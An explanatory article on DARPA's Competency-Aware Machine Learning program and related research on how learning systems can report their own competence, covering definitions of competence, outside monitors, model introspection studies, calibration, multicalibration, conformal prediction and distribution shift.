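# DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program and machines that report their own competence

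## What DARPA asked for in 2019

Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in January 2019, opened it to proposals the next month, and now lists it as complete. CAML concerned machines that report their own competence, meaning how well they can do a given task under given conditions, measured against a stated standard. These machines learn from data or practice, as programs that recognise objects or steer robots often do. Their reports were for people who must decide whether to rely on the machines.

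In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), program manager Jiangying Zhou explained the idea with the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars for a trip at night in the rain. The first car reports that in those conditions it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90 percent accuracy, and that it has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 runs. The rider can use these reports to make an informed choice.

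Zhou left open which car the rider should take. If each run counts as one trial, the second car's one mistake in 100 runs is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true accuracy anywhere from about 94.5 to nearly 100 percent. The first car's 100 mistakes in 1,000 runs put its true accuracy between about 88 and 92 percent. The second car is therefore the better choice, despite its shorter record, if past runs resemble the coming one. But if it made those runs on quiet streets in light drizzle, its 99 percent accuracy may not hold in heavier traffic or rain. A useful report therefore has to give the conditions and experience behind a figure as well as the figure.

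DARPA started the program because learning systems in 2019 could not produce such reports. On the program's web page, *CAML*, the agency acknowledged that these systems perform well in settings similar to those they learned in. But they could not communicate which strategies they followed, how complete their training was for the task at hand, what might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. Users had to rely on testing the system in advance. In the solicitation, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, DARPA argued that complex systems and complex surroundings had made such testing "increasingly unrealistic for end users". The military was interested because conditions in the field change fast, and a machine that needs constant watching saves its operators little work.

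### Classifiers, agents and the gap between training and use

The simplest learning system within CAML's scope is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. To build one that names dog breeds, engineers collect photographs labeled with the correct breed, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until the program labels most of the photographs correctly. Given a new photograph, the classifier assigns each breed a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The breed with the highest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is the answer's confidence score. Engineers measure the classifier's accuracy on photographs they kept out of training.

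Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* (2019) gave the example of a classifier that works flawlessly in broad daylight but might mistake a golden retriever for a black labrador when the sky is cloudy. An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose that nine in ten test photographs show sunshine, and that the classifier gets 99 percent of these right but only 60 percent of the cloudy ones. Its overall accuracy is then about 95 percent, which doesn't describe its performance in either kind of weather. The output for a cloudy photograph may also contain no warning, since the scores for the breeds still add up to 1 and one breed still ranks highest.

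A reinforcement-learning agent has a harder job because it must choose one action after another and deal with the results. Shephard Media, in *Raytheon working on Competency Aware Machine Learning*, compared the training in one CAML project to a video game. The researchers give the system its available choices and the goal, but no rules of play, and it learns which choices work by playing the game repeatedly.

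The standard mathematical form of such a game is the Markov decision process. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, illustrate it with a self-driving truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The process has four parts:

- a set of states *S*: here, the possible positions of the truck and the gang;
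- a set of actions *A*: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put;
- a transition model *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a reward function *R*: −100 for every time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck, +1,000 if the truck arrives safely.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into *T*, that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there.

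A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each earns, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function *V* gives the expected total from a starting state *s*, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The best policy is the one with the highest value. If γ = 0.9 and a truck spends three time steps on the road and arrives at the fourth, its total is −100 − 90 − 81 + 729, or 458. If the gang instead catches it at the fourth step, ending the run, the total is −1,000. If the truck gets through four times in five, the value of the starting state is 0.8 × 458 − 0.2 × 1,000, or roughly 166. This average is enough for the agent to choose its actions, but a dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck needs more information,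 because no run ends near 166 and the number doesn't show the one-in-five chance of losing the doughnuts.

When designers can write down *T* and *R*, an algorithm can in principle find the best policy by working through every combination of state and action. On large problems this takes too long, so designers accept approximations. Many reinforcement-learning agents start without *T* and estimate the value of actions from the results of their own runs.

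Either way, the result rests on assumptions about the world where the system will work. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on an agent's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. The truck's designers would have considered the gang's usual behaviour, but they might not have considered how unusual weather affects the roadside sensors that locate the gang. Some changes don't matter, since a truck that can deliver doughnuts can deliver bread just as well. A requirement added later to save fuel or avoid potholes would matter, because the truck's policy accounted for neither.

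Researchers usually call a change of this kind between training and use a distribution shift. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) created one in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*. They trained a simulated delivery robot to reach its goals on an empty 50-by-50 grid, then put it to work among craters, which damaged it, and patches of dust, which degraded its sensors and made its movements erratic. They left these obstacles out of training so that the robot would not learn to cope with them. The policy was the same in both settings, but the robot's chances of making a delivery changed, and a robot with only a policy has no way to report that change.

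### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. The first was a memory of experiences. A learning system was to discover the conditions it met in operation and record them. In the example of the two cars, this memory would supply the number of earlier runs at night in the rain. People would choose some of the entries before learning began, and the system was to find others itself.

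The second area concerned task strategies. A strategy is a general pattern in what a system does, such as driving slowly on dirt, rather than a single action, such as braking before a particular rut. DARPA wanted methods that would analyse a system's behaviour, condense it into such patterns and identify what the behaviour depended on. It suggested that the results could be expressed as symbolic rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" for a self-driving car.

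These two areas were meant to inform each other. Suppose a car's designers have it record the road surface and the time of day. An analysis of its driving then shows that the car also brakes earlier on wet roads, a dependence nobody had listed. The system can now add wetness to its memory and track how often it has driven on wet roads and how those trips went. DARPA asked proposers to explain how their memory would incorporate such discoveries as they arose. This is much more demanding than recording a fixed set of conditions, because the system has to work out which conditions to record.

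The third area was competency statements, which the system was to derive from the memory and the strategies together. In a competency statement, the machine tells a person the conditions, its likely strategy and its expected performance. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) gives a sample of what a pilotless aircraft might report: "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes." The sample gives expected performance against a competency standard, the result a person sets as good enough (here, arrival within ten minutes). A complete statement in DARPA's sense would also give the conditions and the strategy, for example that the figure holds in light wind and that the aircraft will probably keep wide of buildings.

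DARPA wanted these statements to help an operator with several machines pick the one that suited the task. It also wanted them to help the operator decide how much to let a machine do alone, based on its likely strategy, and to help the machine adjust its behaviour to the conditions so that it stayed within what its users expected.

The fourth area, which DARPA reserved for the last phase, was demonstrating the work on military platforms to find out whether it was useful in operations. In CU Boulder's *Solving AI’s (over)confidence problem* (2020), Eric Frew, an aerospace engineer on one of the teams, described the kind of decision a soldier might face, such as whether to trust a drone to go over a hill and search for an enemy, and whether its search would be thorough enough.

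### Scope, timetable and teams

Intelligence Community News reported in *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* that the agency would consider problems including object recognition, robot navigation, action planning and decision-making. It did not want solutions handcrafted for one application, and it would not fund new learning platforms. Proposers had to show how a machine could assess itself using a method that would also work for a wide class of other machines.

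DARPA also decided to evaluate how accurately a machine communicated its competence, not how people perceived that competence. This made the program easier to score, because a team could compare a predicted success rate with an observed one without human subjects. The choice is slightly at odds with the program's stated purpose of turning machines from tools into trusted partners. An accurate statement may not help an operator who misreads or ignores it, and a team could in principle do well on DARPA's evaluation without learning whether operators did either.

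The solicitation was also somewhat vague about what the machine should be accurate about. DARPA explained machine competence as "an accurate insight into the machine's skills, experience, and reliability", which describes knowledge of a machine rather than its ability to do the task. A machine that performed poorly but reported its failings accurately would satisfy this wording.

DARPA published solicitation HR001119S0030 on 19 February 2019, with full proposals due on 22 April, and planned three years of research followed by one year of technology demonstrations (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). Zhou, of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, ran the program at the start. By March 2023 Lael Rudd was the project lead, according to *CAML* (2023), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

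The first four contracts, worth $20.9 million in total, went to SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems in September and October 2019, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)*. Charles River Analytics also joined, with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin as partners. Another team worked under contract HR001120C0032, which Conlon and colleagues acknowledge. The team's prime contractor was almost certainly the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which led a CAML grant that included the universities of Colorado and Texas, according to CU Boulder.

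Each team chose its own platform and task for early testing, and only the final tests were to use government equipment. Charles River Analytics' paper *ALPACA*, named after the company's CAML project, describes a wheeled robot that navigates a university campus, while the Colorado researchers planned to test their algorithms on drones. Success rates from these projects therefore cannot be compared directly, because the machines, tasks and conditions were all different.

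## What it means for a machine to be competent, and to know it

Engineers built machines that estimate their own errors long before CAML. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an object from noisy sensor readings, computes the object's position and a range for the likely error. If engineers have tuned the filter correctly, its true errors fall within that range about as often as predicted. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, took the filter as their model for a robot that could judge its limits on a whole task. That is a much bigger problem, because engineers can measure sensor noise in advance, but a task such as a delivery can fail for reasons that nobody has measured or listed.

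In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and two colleagues proposed an early method for autonomous systems to report their "self-confidence". According to Israelsen and Ahmed, experts decided in advance how confident the system should be in each scenario it might meet. A scenario the experts overlooked would therefore have no confidence value. In 2016, a group that included Ahmed began to work out how a machine could compute its self-confidence from its own planning calculations, so that nobody had to rate every scenario by hand.

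Another group of universities studied the same problem under the name "proficiency self-assessment". The Department of Defense gave their project, SUCCESS, $7.5 million over five years, according to UMass Lowell's *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*. In May 2018, eight months before DARPA announced CAML, Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2018) described plans to test the methods on search tasks, such as moving a robot's limbs to look at hidden objects. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines proficiency as how likely a robot is to accomplish a task, and how fully, within a given time and across a given range of surroundings, relative to a standard.

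### Three definitions

Israelsen and colleagues define competence as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of an agent if it is to do its tasks to a desired standard. Skills are general abilities, while behaviours are what the agent does and achieves on a particular task. Read literally, the definition describes a requirement rather than an ability. The paper uses a second term, competency assessment, for the degree to which the agent can meet that requirement.

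The standard comes from outside the machine. For the doughnut truck, it might be a delivery time, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts or a maximum number of police tickets. Competence can therefore change while the machine stays the same. A truck that completes 80 percent of its deliveries is good enough for a bakery that requires 75 percent, but not for a hospital that requires 95 percent.

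*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) measures competence by how little human help a system needs. It uses four levels of autonomy: a person does the action, approves it beforehand, watches and can take over, or is absent. A system's "true competence" is the highest level it can handle without a person overriding it. This level can vary by situation, so a car might drive alone on a clear highway but need a watchful driver in the rain.

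An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to write down a standard, because the overrides show what people will accept. But the measurement also depends on the supervisor. A nervous supervisor who takes the wheel at every junction lowers the car's measured competence without any change in its driving. The top level is also difficult to measure because nobody is watching who could override the car, so the evidence that it can drive alone has to come from supervised runs.

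CAML describes a machine's competence in terms of conditions, strategies and expected performance. Allen (2021), who led BAE's project, calls these the why, the how and the result in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems*. One of Allen's test systems was a simulated pursuer chasing a faster target. It sometimes caught the target using an L-shaped manoeuvre with a 90-degree turn. A human partner who knows only that the pursuer has a 90 percent chance of success may lose faith in it when it seems to head the wrong way. If the partner also knows the strategy, they can expect the turn and plan around it. Allen adds that a high forecast deserves less trust if the machine's strategy looks random.

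The same machine can be competent under one definition and incompetent under another. Suppose a drone finds 95 percent of the people it searches for, but flies so low over houses that its supervisor always takes control there. Under Israelsen and colleagues' definition, the drone is competent if the standard covers only the people found, but incompetent if it also covers height. Under Basich and colleagues' definition, its competence over houses is low however many people it finds. A CAML report would give the 95 percent and the low flying, and let the operator judge. Israelsen and colleagues' definition is the easiest to test because it requires someone to state the standard. Autonomy levels and strategies are better understood as useful things to work out about a competent machine than as rival definitions of competence.

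### Accuracy, confidence, familiarity and hardware

A high average accuracy can hide low competence in some conditions, as with the dog-breed classifier on cloudy days. Allen tested a classifier that classified a simulated robot's camera images by whether an obstacle blocked the way. It was right on 96 percent of its training images but only 69 percent of a test set with new obstacles and arrangements. Conversely, a classifier with poor average accuracy across all weather may be excellent at noon in sunshine, and its owner may need it only at noon.

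A confidence score applies to one output, whereas competence concerns the whole task. A robot at a fork between two equally good roads may have only 50 percent confidence in each turn, even though either road will take it to its destination. A system can also fail despite high scores. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes learning systems that are "confidently wrong" after seemingly incidental changes in their surroundings. Calibration makes scores match observed frequencies, but it does not turn a score for one output into a forecast for the whole task.

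Familiarity is how closely current inputs resemble those the system was trained on. Allen distinguishes it from competence with the example of a machine searching 1,000 images for airplanes. A hundred of the images are unlike anything in its training, so a person should check them. The other 900 are familiar, but the machine is still likely to do badly on ten of them, perhaps because it did badly on similar images before. A check for familiarity alone would not flag those ten. Conversely, a truck on its first trip along an empty, straight road is in an unfamiliar place but will probably manage.

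Hardware health matters to competence only when it affects the task. A car with no faulty parts may still be unable to drive safely on a night too dark for its software to judge distances. A drone with a dead camera can still follow a satellite-navigation route over open fields. Israelsen and colleagues define the agent as algorithms, models and data, and treat hardware as part of the context it works in. The same agent can therefore be competent on one vehicle but not on another whose processor overheats.

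A hardware fault can also show up as unfamiliar input. When Allen simulated a camera falling out of its housing, with the classifier unchanged, the number of similar past images that BAE's software could find dropped from about 10,000 to about 200.

### Before, during and after a task

An assessment made before a task helps a person decide whether to assign it. One made during the task can prompt a change of plan, and one made afterwards can guide repairs or further training. Israelsen and colleagues describe a dispatcher who decides whether to send a truck, reconsiders when some roads close, and afterwards asks whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

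The available evidence also depends on when the machine makes its assessment. Before the run, it has to rely on simulations and past experience. During and after the run, it can compare its forecast with the trace, the record of states, actions and rewards. Early assessments are therefore the least certain, but they are often the most valuable because the dispatcher can still decide not to send the truck.

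Assessing performance after the event can be difficult for a machine. A truck can easily check whether it arrived, but it is harder for a drone that found nobody behind a hill to determine whether the area was empty or its search was poor.

### Does an outside monitor count as self-knowledge?

Suppose a second program reads a robot's sensors and forecasts when the robot will fail. It is unclear whether the robot now knows its own competence or only the second program does. Norton and colleagues define self-assessment as assessment "performed by the robot about itself", and compare it to the introspection of human experts. Israelsen and colleagues define the evaluator more broadly, as either the agent itself or a separate module that monitors it.

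In an interview with Aviation Today (2020), Zhou said CAML aimed to give learning systems "a form of self-awareness". In the same article, BAE described its MindfuL software as able to "audit" such a system, a job that outsiders normally do.

Allen describes a design closer to an audit, in which a supervisor called MindfuL is attached to the obstacle classifier. While the team prepares it, the software groups the classifier's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons output, into strategies. In operation it no longer needs the activations. It condenses each camera image into a short summary and predicts the classifier's strategy from that summary alone. It predicts whether the classifier is right from the summary and the classifier's answer.

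If someone replaced the classifier, MindfuL would therefore keep predicting the old one's strategies. MindfuL has learned about the classifier much as a driving instructor learns a pupil's weak points, and the classifier has no access to what MindfuL learned. Calling the two a single machine that contains information about itself answers the question by changing what counts as the machine, and the same reasoning would make the instructor and pupil one self-aware driver.

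The source of a forecast may not matter to an operator. A warning that a car will misjudge distances in the dark is equally useful whether it comes from the driving software or an outside monitor. Outside monitors are also easier to reuse. According to Allen, only two of MindfuL's 14 components need significant changes for a new application, and MindfuL could forecast the performance of systems that are not neural networks.

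Some research on language models also suggests that a system has little advantage in judging itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model truly introspects only if it judges itself better than another model with the same outside information does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a test of this kind to two models. The researchers trained each model to predict its own behaviour, then trained the other to predict that behaviour from the same data, and the other model predicted it just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were correct. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted models' behaviour better than they did themselves when both read the same record of past behaviour. The outside model's predictions had a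 correlation of 0.28 with what the models went on to do, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

However, an outside monitor cannot detect a failure that leaves no sign in the data it watches. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the doughnut truck on one road network with two policies, one from a planning algorithm that had finished running and one from an algorithm that had not. With the unfinished policy, every run ended with a total reward below zero. A monitor watching only the roads would have seen the same network with either policy.

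BAE's researchers also described a check that would need information from inside the network. In an example from *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), a network normally uses one strategy in darkness and another only in sunshine. If it uses the sunshine strategy in the dark, something is probably wrong. A monitor has to read the network's activations to notice the mismatch, because the paper defines strategies by activations. Predicting the strategy from the image would only give the one the network normally uses in the dark.

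In work funded by the Office of Naval Research, Cao et al. (2023) describe a method called assumption-alignment tracking. It starts from the assumptions that designers made when they wrote a robot's decision-making algorithms. Small programs check whether each assumption still holds, and a statistical model uses the results to predict the robot's performance. Whoever writes these checks has to know how the algorithms work.

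The evidence from language models is also mixed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained small classifiers called probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read the model's own internal states, and others read a different model's states. Over full test sets, the two kinds did about equally well in most comparisons. But the models were right or wrong on the same questions 75 to 80 percent of the time, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether a question was hard for models in general. Where the models differed, probes of the model's own states did about 5 percent better on factual questions but no better in mathematics. A plausible reason is that each model has stored different facts, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from the problem itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)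 also found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers.

Here, "self" can refer to the information a forecast uses or to the program that makes it. In the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues, a separate probe made every forecast, and the advantage came from the states it read. The information matters more to an operator because it determines what a monitor can warn about, whether or not the monitor counts as part of the machine. A monitor that receives only camera images can warn about darkness, but it needs the planner's internal state to warn about an unfinished plan.

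### Perceived and actual competence

A machine's report of high competence may be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish perceived competence, which an assessment reports, from actual competence. They compare the gap to the Dunning-Kruger effect, a bias in which people with little ability at a task overestimate how well they do it. The psychologist David Dunning argues that they misjudge their work because judging it takes the same knowledge as doing it well.

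The comparison works best for a machine that plans and assesses itself with the same model of the world. If the motorcycle gang is slower in the truck's model than in reality, the truck will choose roads where the gang can catch it, but its simulations will show it arriving safely. A standard set by a person gives some protection, because the truck cannot lower it. But as the authors acknowledge, this protection is limited when the data behind the assessment come from the machine's own model of the task.

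The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Dunning-Kruger effect describes poor performers who overestimate themselves, whereas a truck whose model set the gang's speed too high would underestimate itself for the same reason. The effect is also a pattern across people of differing ability, and the authors offer it as an analogy, not as a finding that weaker machines are more overconfident. People have to judge their performance with the same mind that performs, but engineers could train a separate monitor on situations that the main system never saw, so that the two would not share the same gaps.

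Allen's results show that separation alone is not enough. MindfuL learned to predict the obstacle classifier's successes and failures from the classifier's own training images, and on those images its predictions were right 98.8 percent of the time. On a test set of new obstacles, where the classifier's accuracy fell to 69 percent, MindfuL's fell to 68 percent. Allen compared this with the 50 percent expected from guessing, but that baseline is too low, because a monitor that always predicted success would have been right 69 percent of the time. MindfuL may still have caught some failures, but if so, it also raised false alarms.

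## Why a calibrated confidence score is not a statement of competence

A calibrated confidence score falls short of a competence report in several ways. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to every answer, and engineers can calibrate these scores, which makes them accurate in one exact sense. But a calibrated score averages over conditions, and it holds only for data like those the engineers used to set it. It covers one output rather than a task, leaves out the consequences of errors, gives no reasons, and is not available before the input arrives. Researchers have replies to all of these objections, and some of the replies are good.

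### How engineers measure and correct calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, express this as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

where *Ŷ* is the classifier's answer, *Y* the correct label and *P̂* the confidence score.

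No finite test set has enough answers with exactly the same score to check this directly. Engineers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, in which larger bins count for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf is their average score. Suppose a classifier's answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average score of 0.9, and 80 percent of them are correct. The second has 40 answers with an average score of 0.6, and 65 percent of them are correct. The classifier's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8 percent.

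That would have been typical in 2017. Guo and colleagues found calibration errors mostly between 4 and 10 percent, usually because the networks were overconfident. Training rewards a network for putting a high probability on the correct label. Once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, even though its accuracy on new images does not justify it.

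The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, changes a single number. A classifier first computes a raw value *z* for each class and then converts these values into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw value by a constant *T* before the conversion, so that the new confidence score is

*q̂* = maxₖ [exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)]

With raw values of 4, 2 and 0, the original score is 0.87. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled images held out of training. On a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

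A classifier with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be inaccurate. One that guesses among ten equally common classes, with a score of 0.1 each time, is perfectly calibrated but right only 10% of the time. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) similarly cautions that a calibrated model may still be wrong frequently in medicine and criminal law. An operator could at least tell from the guesser's low scores not to rely on it, but a calibrated classifier can also fail without giving low scores.

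### One average over day and night

A hypothetical detector names the object in each camera image, choosing among dozens of kinds. Nine in ten images are taken in daytime, and the detector is right on 99 percent of those. At night it is right on 9 percent. It gives every answer a score of 0.9. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. An operator who trusts the score at night will be misled 91 times in 100. Neither temperature scaling nor any other correction that uses only the score can fix this, because the score is the same for day and night images.

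The constant score makes this an extreme case. A real network would probably give lower scores at night, though perhaps not low enough. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a milder version: a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60 percent of them have it, but the group contains one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where only 20 percent do. They split a classifier's expected error into three parts:

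expected error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. The irreducible loss comes from chance and would remain even with the best possible scores. For the day-and-night detector, the average squared difference between the score and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.09. If lighting alone affects the detector's chance of being right, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.073 and the irreducible loss is 0.017. About four-fifths of the error therefore comes from giving day and night the same score, which the ECE does not measure.

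The grouping loss of a real network is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for each image. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a lower bound by dividing images with similar scores into regions and comparing success rates across the regions. They detected grouping loss in vision and language networks, notably after a distribution shift.

One remedy is to calibrate the detector separately for day and night. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) generalised this idea as multicalibration. For every group in a chosen collection, which may overlap, and every score *v*, the average true probability among the group's members with that score must lie within a small margin α of *v*. The paper's algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this rule, corrects the predictions there and repeats the search. If the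 groups included day and night, the detector would have to give scores of about 0.99 by day and 0.09 at night, so the operator would know not to rely on it after dark.

The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and that a program can identify from the available data. Dark images qualify because their darkness can be measured, but images taken after a recent change of camera supplier qualify only if someone adds that change to the inputs. Protecting every possible group would require almost perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also point out that some groups are visible only in hindsight. If a forecaster predicts an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and two stay dry, the forecaster had no reason to treat those two differently unless something set them apart beforehand. A competence report likewise cannot single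 out failures in advance if nothing in the available data distinguishes them.

Multicalibration originated in fairness research, and companies have made limited use of it. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to earlier methods that required engineers to define every group by hand. The paper's method runs in hundreds of models at Meta. Users list features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups. The software trains decision trees on these features and the model's current predictions to find combinations where the predictions are too high or too low. It corrects those predictions and repeats until results on separate data stop improving. In live tests, it did significantly better than Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, it reduced ECE for 86 percent of them.

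Some models need less of this correction than others. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports one uncorrected model that already had a low error across groups, although correction generally reduced the error further. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tasks where ordinary calibration gave better results across groups than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. Someone still has to supply the feature that separates the good cases from the bad. Group calibration therefore resolves the objection for a common condition that is recorded in the data, such as darkness, but not for a condition that is missing from the data.

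Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, about a list of labels instead of a score. The engineer picks a tolerable error rate, say 10 percent, and takes 99 labeled images that the network did not train on. For each image, the engineer computes 1 minus the probability that the network gave the correct label, sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and notes the 90th, *q*. For a new image, the program then lists every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. The list contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90 percent:

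P(*Y* is in the list) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.1

The guarantee holds however bad the network is, provided the new image and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 images was equally likely. A poor network produces long lists, which are a useful warning. But the 90 percent is again an average over all images. If nine in ten images were taken by day, lists that contained the correct label 99 percent of the time by day and 9 percent of the time at night would satisfy it exactly. Engineers can guarantee 90 percent in each group by repeating the procedure for each one, but they need to know the groups and have enough labeled images from all of them. In general, no procedure can give a meaningful guarantee for every individual image.

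### Data unlike the calibration data

All these methods assume that future images will resemble the labeled ones. Suppose the owner of the day-and-night detector moves it to a mine, where every image is dark. The detector still gives scores of 0.9, but its accuracy is now 9 percent. Even group calibration for darkness may fail there, because a dark tunnel differs from a dark street.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of calibration after a shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted the test images of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across these distorted sets; a higher ECE means worse calibration.

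| ECE after distortion (percent) | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped on these images, but much less when they were strongly distorted. On deliberately scrambled advertising data, it made the probabilities worse.

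The ensembles did best. An ensemble is a set of networks that start training from different random values and whose probabilities the program averages. If three of five networks give an obstacle a probability of 0.98 and the other two give it 0.02, each network is confident, but the average is only about 0.6 because the networks disagree. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Computing time and memory still grow in proportion to the number of networks, as Rabiee and Biswas (2023) note in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*. They instead train a second model to predict a vision system's errors. An ensemble also does not guarantee a reliable score, because networks that all trained on daytime images may make the same mistake at night, each with high confidence.

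*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent network designs, unlike earlier ones, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Distorting the images lowered the networks' accuracy but also their expected calibration error (ECE). A shift in the data tends to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, and here the increase partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. The ECE therefore fell without the networks becoming better at recognising their own errors.

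Correcting the underconfidence first removes this accidental protection. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent network, from 9.4 to 1.6 percent on ordinary photographs, but it made the network's calibration worse on especially difficult ones. It also raised the ECE of another network, EVA, by 3.4 percentage points at the strongest level of distortion. In several networks retrained on images of skin lesions, the older pattern returned, and calibration got worse as accuracy fell.

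Real shifts are often subtler than artificial distortion. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them after changes such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Models that started from a large pre-trained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, also helped single models. But better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on unshifted data. Ensembles improved both, and ensembles of models built on pre-trained networks gave the best results overall.

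The trade-off may be avoidable. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) presents a training method that reached an ECE of 2.36 percent on shifted tissue images while preserving calibration on ordinary data. It beat every other method compared on that dataset but was only competitive on two others.

The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but it still holds. These results come from collections where researchers had the correct labels and could check the scores. An operator in a new place has no labels and cannot tell whether the shift is one that a given method handles well. Checking the calibration would require labeling images from that place, and those labels could also be used to measure the detector's accuracy there directly.

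### From one image to a whole trip

Confidence scores that are calibrated for every image still don't determine how likely a robot is to complete a task without error. Suppose a robot processes 100 images on each trip, and its detector has a well-calibrated score of 0.99 on every image. If the errors are independent, the chance of a trip without any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each trip has either 100 errors or none, the chance is 99 percent. If every trip has exactly one error, on a random image, the chance is zero. The scores are identical in all three cases, and so is the average of one error per trip.

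Errors often cluster because the images share the same conditions. Suppose the day-and-night detector from the earlier example takes trips of ten images, each trip entirely by day or entirely at night, and its errors are otherwise independent. Multiplying the ten scores of 0.9 suggests that 35 percent of trips will be free of errors. The actual figure is about 81 percent, which includes 90 percent of the daytime trips and practically none of the night trips.

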